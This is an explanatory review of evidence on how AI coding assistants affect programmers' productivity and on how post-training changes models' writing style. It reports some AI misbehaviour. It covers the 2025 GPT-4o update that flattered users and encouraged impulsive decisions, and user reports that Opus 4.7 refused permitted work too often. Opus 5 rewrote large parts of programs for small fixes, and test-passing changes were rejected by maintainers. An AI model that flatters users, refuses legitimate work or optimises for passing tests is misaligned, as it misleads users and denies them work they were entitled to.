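People without AI took about 400 seconds per task, and people using GPT-3.5 took nearly a fifth less time. GPT-3.5 was the only model that saved a statistically significant amount of time, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished.

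Better benchmark scores brought diminishing returns in how fast people worked. Among the chat models, Code Llama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, and people worked 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than Code Llama 34B, but people worked only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. People's speed with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 also didn't differ significantly. The benefit also depended on the task. AI reduced the time people took on data manipulation by 26% but increased it on algorithm problems by 11%.

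Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't track productivity, mainly because people accepted fewer suggestions from Code Llama 34B (5%) than from the 7B version (9%) but worked faster with the larger model. Chance could explain the difference in acceptance rates, so this is weak evidence that people preferred the model that helped them less. If they did, their comments suggest why. They complained that the 34B model's suggestions often ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of the other two models. People may dislike a slow assistant even when it saves them time overall.

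### Felt speed and measured speed

We can learn little about experts who know their code well from short tasks given to students. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR ran a randomized trial with 16 developers working on large, established projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

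The researchers defined the effect as

S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) published its first results in February 2026, based on ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows what people expected and what both trials measured.

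| Estimate | Change in time with AI (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the first trial | −39 | – |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38 | – |
| Developers' forecast | −24 | – |
| Developers' own estimate afterward | −20 | – |
| Measured, first trial | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| Measured, second trial, returning developers | −18 | −38 to +9 |
| Measured, second trial, new developers | −4 | −15 to +9 |

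In the first trial, a task that would have taken two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken about an hour and 36 minutes. Developers' reports that a new model makes them faster are therefore weak evidence unless someone also times their work.

The first trial doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to the setting. The projects had very high standards, and the developers already knew the code well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

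The second trial's results suggest that AI was saving developers time by late 2025, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

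Such choices hide the largest gains. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 24%, but if the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment measures 10%. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It believes the true saving is likely larger than its estimates but can't say by how much.

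Even a correct measure of speed can overstate usefulness, because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks faster. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although nobody needed it much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

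The survey's respondents may have been unusually enthusiastic, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between how fast people felt they worked and how fast they actually did, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people claimed a tenfold increase or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

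Records of finished work don't depend on people's memories, but they have other weaknesses. Epoch AI studied the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex and had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would take an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. This suggests a real increase in output, but it doesn't show how much of the output was valuable or what the same engineers would have done without AI.

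### Whether maintainers would merge the code

A maintainer usually reviews a change to a shared project before deciding whether to merge it. Tests are an imperfect substitute for this review. They can be too strict, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, because they were written to check one particular change. They can also be too lenient because they don't check everything.

METR measured how lenient the tests in SWE-bench Verified are. Four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for differences of opinion among reviewers. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate received an adjusted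 score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the share of tasks with an acceptable change was 24 points lower than the benchmark score. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5's changes had substantially more code quality problems than those of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

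The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. METR thinks better prompts and feedback could fix many of the faults, so the study shows how far a benchmark score can overstate usefulness, but doesn't show a fixed limit on what the models can do.

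FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, turns maintainers' standards into a score. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer listed the faults that would block a merge and the qualities that would merely be nice to have. A solution with any blocking fault scores 0. Otherwise, its score is

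(total weight of the criteria it meets) / (total weight of all criteria)

Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The grader checks the tests the model wrote by running them on the original, faulty program, where they should fail. Other checks penalize changes to unrelated files, and an LLM judge grades readability and design.

One task required all warnings to be printed through a single function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. The maintainer treated this as a reason to block the merge, although the code would have passed a test of its output.

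Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. The table compares scores on versions 2.0 and 1.1, using each model's best level of reasoning effort.

| Model | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 1.1 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
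| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | −21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | −26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | −26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the new version, at 45.5%. A solution without blocking faults can still lose points for style, so the share of the model's solutions without such faults is at least as high as its average score. Maintainers therefore wouldn't necessarily reject more than half of its changes.

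The stricter standard widened the gap between models that had scored similarly. SWE-2 was less than five points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and more than 21 points behind on version 2.0. One possible reason is that some developers reward their models mainly for passing tests, which would teach them nothing about unstated conventions. But the models also differ in size, pretraining and tools, so the scores aren't enough to confirm this. Training one model twice, with and without rewards for meeting maintainers' criteria, would test the explanation directly. Jing and colleagues' experiment on program speed suggests the choice of reward could matter a great deal.

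### Comparing base and tuned versions in real use

Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of a post-training choice. LMArena, Copilot Arena and FrontierCode compare whole products, so a large gap between two models could come from any part of their development. METR's trials compare work with AI to work without it.

RealHumanEval comes closest to comparing a base model with its tuned version. It used the base versions of Code Llama for automatic suggestions and the instruction-tuned versions for chat. People worked at roughly similar speeds with both. Across all the models in the study, they rated chat as significantly more helpful than automatic suggestions. Because people used the base and tuned versions through different interfaces, these results don't establish that instruction tuning makes a model more pleasant to use without making its users faster.

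But the two versions also differed in when they offered help. Suggestions appeared whenever someone stopped typing for more than two seconds, which some participants said disrupted their thinking, while the chat assistant answered only when asked. Either difference could explain the ratings. With only about 25 to 35 people using each version, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in speed. The GPT-3.5 results don't help settle the question, because the version that supplied the suggestions had also been instruction-tuned.

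Showing both versions in the same editor would remove this problem, but the tuned version would need a suitable prompt. Chi and colleagues found that chat models were almost unusable for filling gaps in code with standard prompts. Most of the errors were faulty formatting or repeated code, much like the surplus code in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*. The researchers then told the models to repeat some of the code on either side of the gap, and removed the repeated parts automatically. On a test of 1,640 gaps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 56.1% to 73.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. Programmers using the standard prompts might have blamed tuning for poor performance that a better prompt could largely correct.

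Olmo 3's published checkpoints would allow a better experiment. Researchers could show programmers suggestions from the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints in random pairs, using the same editor throughout and the best prompt for each checkpoint. Detecting a 53% win rate reliably would take about 2,200 votes per pair, so all three pairs would need fewer votes than Copilot Arena collected in three months. To test programmers' first choices, researchers could also record whether the accepted code was still there a week later.

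## What happened when released models changed

AI companies update their models every few months, sometimes without changing the name users see. Each update resembles an experiment, because many people give the old and new versions similar work. But outsiders rarely know everything that changed, and a new answer format or a server fault can look like an effect of training.

### GPT-4's code and the extra formatting marks, 2023

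In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked both for solutions to 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming, and submitted the replies to the site unedited. The site accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the result seemed to confirm it.

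Much of the June version's drop in coding performance came from formatting. It usually put three backticks before and after its program. Chat windows use these marks to display text as code, but in Python they cause a syntax error. When critics removed the marks and resubmitted the programs, the June version solved more problems than the March version had.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, found a similar problem in the study's mathematics test. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number in the test was prime. When they tested composite numbers, the March version classified nearly all of them as prime too, while the June version classified nearly every number as composite. The update had changed the model's usual guess, and neither version could reliably do the task.

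The change in behavior still mattered to some users. Software that ran GPT-4's replies directly would have stopped working in June, even though the code in them had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a change in what a model does by default is poor evidence of a change in what it can do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

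OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and the company released it.

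The company thought that the new reward had weakened the influence of its main one, which had been holding flattery in check. In a hypothetical example, the main reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.90 to 0.64. If they make up 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70. Training then favors flattery, even though neither reward has become less accurate.

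This case is stronger causal evidence than most, because OpenAI knew what it had changed and the flattery receded when it restored the old version. But the rollback reversed every change at once, including fresher data and new ways of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI suspected that changes that looked harmless separately had done damage together. Training the same update without the ratings would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

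The episode also provides little evidence about coding or fiction. It is more relevant to usefulness, since people can rate a reply as soon as they read it but may not learn for weeks whether its advice was good.

### A server fault that looked like a worse model

A model's answers can get worse even when its parameters stay the same. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic notice about a fault in August 2025. For 56.5 hours, some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 received less intelligent or malformed answers, and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, sometimes had trouble using other software. A new version of the inference stack, the software that runs the model for customers, caused the fault, and Anthropic went back to the old version.

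Willison considered the case notable because complaints about declining quality are often unfounded. Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's parameters without changing its version number.

Anthropic's fuller account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three overlapping faults that August and September. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third, a compiler bug, could make the software drop the most probable next token.

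These faults affected some users more than others because once a request reached the wrong kind of server, later requests in the conversation tended to go there too. One programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

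Someone who compared Claude's coding in July and late August could easily have wrongly blamed new training for the difference. To avoid this mistake, researchers can run the same problems every day on the same named version, through more than one cloud provider. A sudden drop that later disappears suggests a problem with the servers rather than new training.

The capabilities a customer gets can also depend on the price they pay. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes another wave of complaints about Claude's intelligence in April 2026, when companies were increasingly reserving advanced capabilities for more expensive plans. Two people discussing "Claude" may therefore be using different services, and the complaints alone can't show whether training was the cause.

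### Complaints about prose as coding improved

By early 2026, many programmers thought models had become far better at coding. Willison (2026) called GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, an inflection point at which models could suddenly solve many harder coding problems.

GPT-5.2's writing was less popular. At a public question session in January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had got it wrong. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that because its capacity was limited, it sometimes neglected one area while focusing on another. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, an earlier model people liked for its prose.

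Similar complaints about other models followed. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected a week of Reddit posts in which heavy users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT described answers as wordy, performative and hard to follow. Some had gone back to older versions. The site exists to document AI's failings, and satisfied users seldom post, so the collection can't show how common these complaints were.

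Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, lists complaints about Claude alongside its release dates. Users reported that Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was worse than its predecessor and refused too often. That month, users of Claude Code filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals, more than in any earlier month. But such a count can rise simply because more people use the product, and 35 is small for a popular one. Within a week of Opus 5's release in July, users complained that it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug.

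People disagree about when the decline began. Some people now remember Opus 4.6 as the last Anthropic model that wrote well, but people complained about its prose when it came out in February 2026. According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, Jasmine Sun's article in *The Atlantic* goes back much further, and she blames post-training for suppressing the whimsy of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

The complaints also describe different faults. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) objects to short, punchy sentences, while many of the Reddit users objected to long, dense answers. cmart doubts that millions of small human preferences produced Claude's style through RLHF, because centuries of competition for readers never pushed human writing in that direction. cmart also points out that GPT-5 and Gemma 4 write more normally, and that models trained partly on Claude's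 output, such as Kimi K3, sound like Claude. A model could therefore pick up a style from its training data even if its developer never rewarded that style.

*Is AI getting *worse* at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) quotes the broadest explanation, from a call for startups by Jared Friedman of Y Combinator, a firm that funds new companies. Friedman argues that models have got worse at writing as they got better at coding and mathematics. He calls the problem structural because the rewards that improve code "actively flatten voice and style." He offers no data, and his pitch depends on the big companies being unable or unwilling to fix the problem, so it's best read as an informed opinion about a business opportunity.

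If Altman is right that OpenAI merely neglected writing, the company could put more effort into writing without changing its coding training. If Friedman is right that coding rewards damage prose, more coding training will keep making prose worse unless the developer counteracts the effect. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with the same writing data but different amounts of reinforcement learning on code. If prose got worse as coding training increased, neglect alone couldn't explain it.

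Comparing successive releases can't isolate the effect of post-training because too much else changes between them. The newsletter Every reported that GPT-5.5 had a newly pretrained base model, but its reviewers found that GPT-5.5 could still be bland. That blandness might come from post-training, but it might also come from pretraining data similar to that of earlier models.

### Anthropic's explanation for Claude's writing

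In September 2026, Jackson Kernion, an engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude at Anthropic, explained why Opus 4.6 had been the company's last model to write really well. According to *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he said Anthropic had concentrated more on mathematics and code in later models. It had also trained them heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models, which he considered the main cause of the odd style that users call "Claudish."

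On this account, the models learned to write for other models instead of people. A language model can keep far more of a text in working memory than a person can, and it picks up subtler hints. It may easily follow an explanation that leaves out connecting words and refers back to a detail from 20 paragraphs earlier. If the reward depends on whether another model understands the explanation, training gives the writing model no incentive to restore the connecting words.

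Kernion believed that the more a developer trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward concise explanations that people can follow. He thought Anthropic had found a better balance in Opus 5.5, and he liked its writing more than that of any model since Opus 4.6. But he didn't claim that it wrote better than Opus 4.6, and he said the problem was hard and the company was still working on it.

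Staff like Kernion know things outsiders can't find out, such as which tasks a company added to training and what it intended to reward. His statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to explain things to other models. He also admitted that several of the company's products wrote worse than an older one, and an employee has little reason to invent that.

Kernion's account is much weaker evidence that this training caused the style. He reported no comparison between a model trained on these explanations and an otherwise identical one that wasn't, and an engineer who watches many changes happen together can misjudge which one mattered. He also spoke the day after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, when it was convenient to describe a problem and its fix. Altman's remarks have similar limits. They establish where OpenAI put its effort, but not what GPT-5.2 would have written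 if the company had divided that effort differently.

Anthropic's claims for the new models fit Kernion's account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in coding and mathematical reasoning. Oberoi (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*, quotes early testers who found its writing clearer, including an engineer who compared it to that of "a good colleague." *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, also writes more clearly than the previous generation, and that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 10.3% to 70.6%.

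If these claims are right, a model can get better at code without getting worse at prose, which counts against the strongest reading of Friedman's "structural" problem. Improving code may still tend to worsen prose, and Anthropic may have worked hard to offset that. But Anthropic chose both the testers and the quotations, and Maier objects that customers can't check a company's comparison of its own models, however honest it is.

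### Measuring what makes text hard to read

Researchers outside the company can at least compare the models' sentences. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. They tested nine recent models (four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and five small models from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families.

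Most of the models held conversations on ten everyday topics with a user simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five real software projects and discussed their fixes. All 14 models wrote persuasive essays on topics from American schools.

| Feature | Example | Human text used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the book the professor wrote" | Film subtitles, Stack Exchange, school essays |
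| Related words far apart | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" | Film subtitles, Stack Exchange, school essays |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Film subtitles, Stack Exchange, school essays |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | School essays |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | School essays |
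| Rare word sequences | "verified red against the original" | School essays |

All nine larger models used rare word sequences, and inanimate subjects with such verbs, more often than the human writers did. Most also put related words farther apart, strung more nouns together and left out "that" more often in conversation.

The human comparisons are imperfect. For the two features on which all nine models exceeded people, the human texts were essays by students in grades 6 to 12. Clark and colleagues kept only essays with high marks, but a good newspaper columnist might also use rarer phrases than a good 15-year-old. For conversation, they compared the models with film subtitles, but advice about buying a house requires more stacked nouns than most film dialogue.

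To control for differences in topic, the researchers machine-translated each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after retranslation, the model could have made the same point more plainly. For almost all the larger models, the original sentences contained more rare word pairs than the retranslated ones. The same was mostly true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses that omit "that."

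Translation programs tend to use common phrasing, so lively human prose would probably lose some of its rare word pairs too. The two Llama models and Olmo's base model changed little under the same treatment, which suggests that translation doesn't cause the whole difference. Retranslating professional human writing would be a stricter check.

The Olmo models are the most informative about post-training, because all three come from the same base. The changes in translation were small for the base model, larger for the Instruct model, and as large for the Think model as for the newest commercial models. Post-training evidently made Olmo's style denser, but the result doesn't show which stage did. The Think model was trained to imitate answers from two other reasoning models before RLVR, and it may have picked up their style. Measuring Olmo's published SFT and DPO checkpoints in the same way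 would help identify the stage responsible.

Clark and colleagues also provide the outside check on Opus 5.5 that Maier found missing, at least for style. They compared it with Opus 5 on seven measures in each of the three settings, and Opus 5.5 had less of the difficult feature in 19 of the 21 comparisons. In eight of the 21, the two models' 95% intervals didn't overlap. The comparisons aren't independent, since the measures come from the same texts, but if each were an independent coin toss, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 9,000 tries. The samples were also small, with only ten conversations and five coding sessions per model.

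This supports the claim that Anthropic's newer model writes more plainly. It doesn't test whether Claude's writing had got worse before that, because the study didn't include Opus 4.6 or any other older version of Claude. The researchers also didn't test the texts on readers. They inferred difficulty from earlier research on each feature, but readers may get used to a phrase like "calendar it" after seeing it a few times. Measuring how quickly and accurately people understand explanations by Opus 4.6, 5 and 5.5 would address both gaps.

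### Training a model to be brief

Clark and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code makes prose denser because it rewards correct answers while limiting the space a model has for reaching them. They tested part of this idea on a small Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence, and its reward for sentence y was

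R = c·f − λ·|y|

Here c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise, |y| is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. The model could write "knew that the answer was wrong" or "knew the answer was wrong." Both are correct, but the second uses one fewer token.

The researchers trained the model with GRPO under four values of λ. They did this both with and without β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and ran each combination three times. The exact solution of the RLHF objective predicts the effect on two correct sentences that differ by Δ tokens:

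log(odds of the short version) = log(starting odds) + λΔ/β

With the researchers' β of 0.04 and a one-token difference, a model with no initial preference would choose the short version 56% of the time if λ were 0.01 and 92% of the time if λ were 0.1. If β is 0, the formula sets no limit on this shift.

The trained models behaved roughly as the formula suggests. When β was 0.04, the preference for short versions grew gradually with λ, but when β was 0, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on. People tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which helps the reader, and a model that nearly always drops it no longer provides this help.

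The habit spread to some constructions that the model had never practiced, and it began to drop "that" from phrases such as "sure that" and "so that." Of four less similar constructions, only one changed, and only when β was 0. In that case, the model shifted from "the roof of the old house" toward "the old house's roof." It did not shift from "in order to" toward "to," although that would have saved two tokens.

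Another result suggests that odd habits can form without a length penalty. With neither that penalty nor the β penalty, one run could end up always using the short version and another never using it, because both versions earned the same reward and nothing held the model to its original mixture. Many newer recipes also omit β, so some of a commercial model's mannerisms could have arisen by accident in a particular training run, without any reward favoring them.

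The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. It is weak evidence about Claude, because the model was tiny, it wrote single sentences, and leaving out "that" is a milder fault than a string of four nouns. Outsiders also don't know whether Anthropic penalized length in the relevant training. A penalty on the length of whole answers would fit poorly with users' complaints that Opus 5 was long-winded, and with Clark and colleagues' coding sessions, where only Opus 5 ever reached the limit on the total length of its replies. A model can write dense sentences and still write too many, but pressure to save tokens would explain the density better than the length.

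The length penalty is also a different cause from the one Kernion named. Researchers could test his explanation by training two copies of one model to explain code, with identical rewards for the code itself. They would reward one copy when another AI model could answer questions about its explanation, and the other when a person could. If people found only the first copy's explanations hard to follow, that would be good evidence that the intended reader affects the prose.
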